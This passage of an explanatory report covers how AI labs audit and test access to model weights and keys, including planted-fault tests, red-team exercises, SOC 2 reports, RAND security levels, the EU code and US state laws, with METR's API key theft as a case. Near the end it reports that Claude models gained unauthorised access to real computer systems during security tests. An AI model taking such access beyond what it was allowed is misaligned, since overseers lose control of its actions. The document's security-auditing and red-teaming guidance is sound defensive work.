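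Read literally, though, the rule would keep any lab that rents all its computing below SL3. A chip needs the weights in readable form to run a model, and the cloud provider owns the chip. Encrypting the weights with the lab's own key doesn't change this, because the provider's key service and machines decrypt them. Such a lab has three options. It can buy its own data centre, which few can afford. It can use hardware that keeps the weights encrypted in memory and releases the key only after the machine proves what software it is running, though the lab then has to trust the hardware's maker. Or it can hold the provider to the lab's own standard and accept some remaining risk, as Anthropic does when it requires partners to have equivalent controls.

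A more workable version of the rule is that no supplier may reach the weights except the one whose chips run them. To audit this, the lab lists every identity outside its own organisation whose effective permissions lead to the weights by any path. Any entry other than the computing provider's own services is an audit finding, whether it is an auditing platform, an evaluation service, a monitoring team, or a second computing provider that the lab used briefly and whose access it never removed.

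Under that rule, a lab aiming for SL3 might divide the work like this:

| Part of the audit | Buy or build | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of cloud policies | Buy, from the cloud itself | Needs no new access, and the provider knows its own rules best |
| Paths between clouds | Buy, with access to settings only | Hard to write, and useful without reading any files |
| Secret scanning | Run bought or free software inside the lab | The scanner reads everything, including the secrets |
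| Night-time alarms | Buy, with file contents removed from the logs | Needs several staff for little daily work |
| Approval and freezing for the weights | Build | Whoever controls it can open the weights |
| Records of owners and exceptions | Build | Only the lab has the knowledge, and products get retired |

The parts a lab builds itself need people to maintain them for years. A lab that can spare two engineers for a home-made approval service this year but none next year would do better to use its cloud provider's approval feature, which at least gets security fixes, and keep the list of approvers short.

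## Outside standards, laws and tests of the audit

Even if a lab divides its audit sensibly between its own staff and its suppliers, it may not know whether the audit catches anything. It can find out by tracking a few figures, planting faults and timing the response, and letting outsiders attack it. Certificates and laws also give customers and regulators some assurance, but they cover much less of what happens to a stolen key than their names suggest.

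### Four figures to track

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of identities covered | Identities on the audit's list ÷ all identities that exist | Nobody knows the second number exactly |
| Age of the oldest unused key | Longest time since anyone used a working key, or since its creation if nobody ever has | A script that tries every key once a month makes them all look used |
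| Time from leak to revocation | From the moment others could read the key to the moment it stopped working | Leaks that are still open drop out of the average |
| Open exceptions | Number of identities and systems exempt from a rule, with the age of each | One exemption on the weights store matters more than 50 elsewhere |

To estimate the first figure, the lab needs a second list that it did not use to build the audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an industry guide for people who audit AI developers, recommends that auditors compare a lab's inventory of models with its training logs, code repositories and release systems. The same check works for identities. Suppose the audit lists 9,000 identities, and a week of cloud logs shows 1,000 active identities, of which 950 are on the list. Coverage is then about 95%, so the audit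 is missing roughly 470 identities. The true number is probably higher, because forgotten service accounts are the most likely to be missing from the list, and any that did nothing that week won't appear in the logs.

The age of the oldest unused key is a better guide than the average age, because a thief needs only one key. The worst case is also more useful than the average for revocation times. If a lab revoked four leaked keys after one, two, three and six hours, the average is three hours. If a fifth key still works after 59 days, as xAI's did, the average stays at three hours because it includes only revoked keys.

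In May 2025, Anthropic's list of planned improvements included better figures on whether it closed exceptions on time, and less time between a risk appearing, being found and being treated. Any lab's figures cover only the faults its audit found, so if a secret scanner breaks, the number of reported leaks falls and the report looks better.

### Planting a fault and timing the response

A test with a known fault avoids that problem, because the testers know what the audit should have found. To test the response to a leaked key, a lab could do the following:

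1. A few people, one of whom has the authority to call off the test, create an access key for an identity that can read only an empty store.
2. They put the key where staff really do leak keys, such as a notebook's saved output, a build log or a chat message, and record the time.
3. They try the key every few minutes until it stops working.
4. They look up when the scanner raised an alarm, and when somebody with the power to revoke the key read it.
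5. They check whether the responders also ended live sessions and searched the log for other uses of the key.

The breakdown in step 4 shows what to fix. If the alarm came after four minutes and the key worked for another three days, a better scanner won't help. The testers should plant the key in private places, because GitHub and AWS may react to a key in a public repository and make the lab look faster than it is. They also have to leave the key off the list of decoys that the lab's scanners ignore.

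Testers can plant an excess permission in the same way, by giving a test notebook a route to a store of dummy weights through a build job but no direct access to the store. A scanner that reads one policy at a time will miss this route, so the test shows whether the search for escalation paths works. Planting faults is also useful where the audit is likely to be weak, such as in a contractor's account, a machine rented outside the main cloud, or a region that the lab seldom uses.

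A perfect score on a few tests proves less than it seems to. If the audit catches all *n* planted faults, the highest miss rate that is still plausible (at the usual 95% confidence) is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 faults this is 14%, and for 60 it is 5%. The calculation also assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones. Software can plant dozens of simple faults a month, but realistic ones take some thought to design.

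### Attacks by invitation

A red team attacks an organisation with its consent to find out what a real attacker could do. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials. Many real intrusions start with working credentials, and providing them saves the team from spending its budget on stealing them. The team can then concentrate on what an attacker could reach with an ordinary engineer's access and how long it takes anyone to notice.

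RAND also asks an SL3 lab for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. Testers examine the layers separately, and if either fails, the whole system fails the test. For a weights store, one exercise could give the testers the session of an engineer approved to read the weights, so that only output limits and alarms can stop them. Another could switch off those limits on a dummy store and see whether the testers can get approval. A lab that runs only one combined exercise may pass because of its stronger layer and learn nothing about the weaker one.

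When a red team fails to reach the weights, the lab knows only that this team found no route in the time it had. A lab needs both red teams and automated analysis, because solvers and graph searches cover every request or path in their models, and people find routes that nobody thought to model.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws, which adds more people to the search. The outside researcher who found the flaw in METR's public transcript page in May 2026 earned one. The page let visitors query a database meant only for results from non-sensitive models, but somebody had accidentally included results from sensitive ones. A review of who could read the database would not have caught the mistake, because the permissions were right for the data that was supposed to be there. METR has since moved its public applications to an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake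 in one can't expose the other.

### What a certificate covers

Customers seldom get to run such tests, so they ask for certificates. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on an organisation's controls, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its certifiers check that an organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to match and keeps reviewing them.

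Auditors usually check controls by sampling, which works well for finding rules that staff often ignore but poorly for finding rare lapses. At the lab with 300 departures a year, for example, an auditor who examines 25 of them to see whether the lab removed access on time would miss any lapse among the other 275.

| Departures handled wrongly | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
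| 15 of 300 | 74% |
| 3 of 300 | 23% |

Software that compares all 300 departures with the cloud's list of live accounts would find every account left open, at least among the accounts it covers. A thief needs only one of these, so the complete check is much more useful than the sample.

METR had an API key stolen about three months after it received a favourable audit opinion. The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed the opinion on December 16, 2025, and it appears in METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), a SOC 2 Type 1 report. The thief took the key from a researcher's own rented server.

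| | The SOC 2 report | The theft |
|---|---|---|
| Where | The production system for testing models, but not developers' sandboxes or non-production accounts | A server outside METR's systems |
| What | Staff access to the systems covered, which METR reviews every quarter | A key that an AI company accepted from whoever held it |
| When | Design as of August 1, 2025 | March 2026 |
| Question | Would these controls be adequate if they worked? | Would anybody notice? |

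Nothing in the report was wrong. Its opinion applies only if the controls operate effectively, and it states that conditions may change. A Type 2 report with the same boundaries would also have missed the server. The boundaries are therefore the first thing to read. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to confirm that such reports cover training environments, data pipelines and the systems that run released models, and to check whether the organisation fixed the problems earlier audits found.

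METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 17, 2026) describes stricter controls than many small organisations have. Staff logged in with hardware-backed authentication, most services accepted only approved devices, and software escalated any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. But someone with a stolen API key doesn't need to log in to METR, and the escalation only works once an alert has been raised.

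The stolen key also belonged to a class that METR deliberately guarded less. METR sorts its data and credentials into four levels, and puts keys for public models in the second lowest so that researchers can work easily. Its strictest rules cover unreleased models and companies' secrets. This arrangement was sensible, but the key's level did not reflect how much a thief could spend with it.

### What RAND asks for at each level

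RAND's benchmarks describe specific controls, so they are more useful than a certificate for judging a lab's access rules. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of access to weights | Which account, and when | Every sensitive action, in a log that nobody can edit | Also software that looks for anomalies, and staff who examine samples |
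| Permissions | The fewest needed, through a small number of set roles | Software tracks who and what can reach each resource, and the lab frequently removes the excess | Nobody has persistent access, and permissions need periodic renewal |
| Proof of identity | Two factors, which may include a text message | A hardware key, for each sensitive action or after a short pause such as 60 seconds | The same |
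| Testing | The lab reviews itself at least once a year | An accredited outside firm tests the system before the lab treats it as secure | Continuous testing by staff, and the outside red team |

At SL2, the second of its five security levels, RAND names entitlement management as an example of tracking software, so a lab at that level needs something close to continuous auditing. RAND counts editing the code or settings that protect the weights as a sensitive action, just like reading the weights. An administrator who changes a weight store's policy therefore has to use a hardware key, and the change is logged. At SL3, making a complete copy of the weights, for example to supply a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

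RAND doesn't define "frequently", so a lab that removes excess permissions every quarter could claim to meet SL2, even if ten grants went stale each day and about 450 stale grants were open on average. The rule against persistent access is clear for people but harder to apply to the servers that answer customers' questions, which need the weights all day. The nearest equivalent for these servers is probably a short-lived token that they have to keep renewing.

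RAND says its benchmarks are meant only to relate security measures to likely results and are not a standard. Nobody issues an SL2 certificate, so a lab that claims the level is usually assessing itself. RAND also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A lab with excellent approval rules can still lose its model weights through one forgotten, less secure copy.

### Measuring access to research ideas

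The benchmarks for model weights rely on keeping the weights in few places. At SL2, for example, weights must stay on servers and off laptops. Research ideas can't be confined that way, so under the separate scale that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, a lab is expected to control which people and systems hold each idea.

At the second level of this scale, managers share sensitive research only with those who need it, and access to code and documents follows people's roles. The lab also withdraws a departing employee's access promptly and asks for confirmation that no company data remains in personal accounts. The third level turns this into a formal system:

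- The lab documents each compartment and keeps a list of the people who may enter it.
- The cloud's access rules enforce the list.
- Administrators get short-lived permissions tied to a stated task, which software then removes.
- Monitoring software records copying between compartments and flags unusual patterns, such as one person gathering files from several of them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs to review the lists regularly against the actual settings, which gives an auditor another figure to track:

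mismatches = (people with access \ people on the list) ∪ (people on the list \ people with access)

People in the first group have access that nobody approved. Those in the second can't do their work and may be borrowing a colleague's account. But even a perfect match covers only files and systems, and the experts consulted for the RAND study rated human weaknesses as highly usable by attackers of every class. The number of people who know a whole method is therefore also worth recording, although a lab can only estimate it.

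### What the law requires

European rules are the most detailed. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties, but developers may comply by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission says signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, to apply the code consistently.

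For weights that a developer has not released, the code's security chapter asks for:

- a register of every device and place that stores a copy;
- alerts when somebody copies weights to a device that the developer doesn't manage;
- explicit authorisation for each person and program with access, enforced by multi-factor authentication, with checks at least every six months;
- a limit on the number of people who can reach the weights without going through a restricted interface;
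- background checks on staff and contractors who can read or change the weights, or manage the systems that control access to them.

Including programs is important, since an audit that covered only people would miss most of a lab's identities. But six months is a long time between checks. If one person a week stops needing access to the weights, an average of 13 people will have access they don't need. The code gives no number for its limit on people with access, and it sets no maximum life for credentials or deadline for revoking leaked ones.

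The outside criminal group described in the code has about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million, which nearly matches the class of attacker that RAND's SL3 should stop. The code's definition of insider threats covers senior managers, senior researchers and AI models that have access to sensitive resources. That is wider than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which leaves out insiders who can request access to systems holding the weights.

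The code is weaker on outside checks. It calls for independent security reviews where a developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is. Frequent red-teaming and periodic tests of employees' integrity apply more generally. None of the security commitment applies to a model less capable than one anybody can download, so protecting a lab's older models may become optional as open models improve.

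American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. It doesn't require specific credential controls. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits from 2028.

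| Rule | Detail on access and credentials | Outside check of security |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Named controls, with a review at least every six months | Reviews where the developer's own expertise falls short |
| California's SB 53 | The developer describes its own practices for securing weights | No required audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly through the developer's published framework | No required annual audit |
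| Illinois's SB 315 | Mainly through the developer's published framework | Annual audit from 2028 |

The Illinois audits could tell outsiders the most, but if auditors measure a lab against its own framework, a lab that promises less can pass more easily. An auditor can check a promise to withdraw unused access to weights within 30 days by taking the list of grants and counting the days, but a promise of "strict access controls" gives the auditor nothing definite to test.

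The EU and California differ on what a lab must report after a theft. The EU code calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five days start when the lab becomes aware that its model was involved, which might take months if the lab doesn't log reads of its weights. California allows 15 days, but its definition of a reportable incident covers unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or injury. A stolen key that only runs public models, like METR's, would probably not count under either rule.

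### What labs publish and what outsiders cannot check

Anthropic and METR both publicly describe their access controls, but METR tests other companies' models and has no frontier weights of its own to protect.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | METR, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive access | A second person approves access to weights, for a limited time | Only the researchers on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers |
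| Removal of access | Approvals expire automatically | Quarterly reviews, and removal within three days of a departure |
| Certificates | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and two others | SOC 2 Type 1 |
| Known gaps | Some exceptions and bypasses, number not given | Causes, length and rough cost of one theft |

Anthropic's certificates are stronger, since a Type 2 report tests whether controls work. Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls but described only some of them. Outside auditors suggested important improvements to its first design, but its report doesn't say what they were. It counted 5.2% of its staff as working in security or related jobs, just above RAND's SL3 figure of 5%, though RAND counts only the security team. METR's account of its own failure is in some ways more informative than either organisation's list of controls, because it shows which controls failed to prevent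 or detect the theft.

Neither account gives the share of identities under audit, the age of the oldest unused key or the result of a timed test. Outsiders also can't see how many people can reach Anthropic's weights through a job or an administrator's account.

A review that the developer invites can fill part of the gap, though the developer chooses the reviewer and controls what it sees. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for an independent review with METR. The EU code defines an independent outsider as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Whether an evaluator that relies on developers for model access and free credits meets that test is debatable. METR showed its account of the two attacks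 to several AI companies before publishing it, and made minor wording changes in response.

A lab could publish a few figures without helping attackers much: its median and slowest times for revoking planted keys, the number of planted faults it missed, its estimated coverage, and the number of exceptions more than 90 days old. An outside auditor could choose the planted faults, so that the lab couldn't pick easy ones, and confirm the results. A thief would learn from these figures roughly how fast the lab reacts, but anyone willing to waste a stolen key can already find that out.
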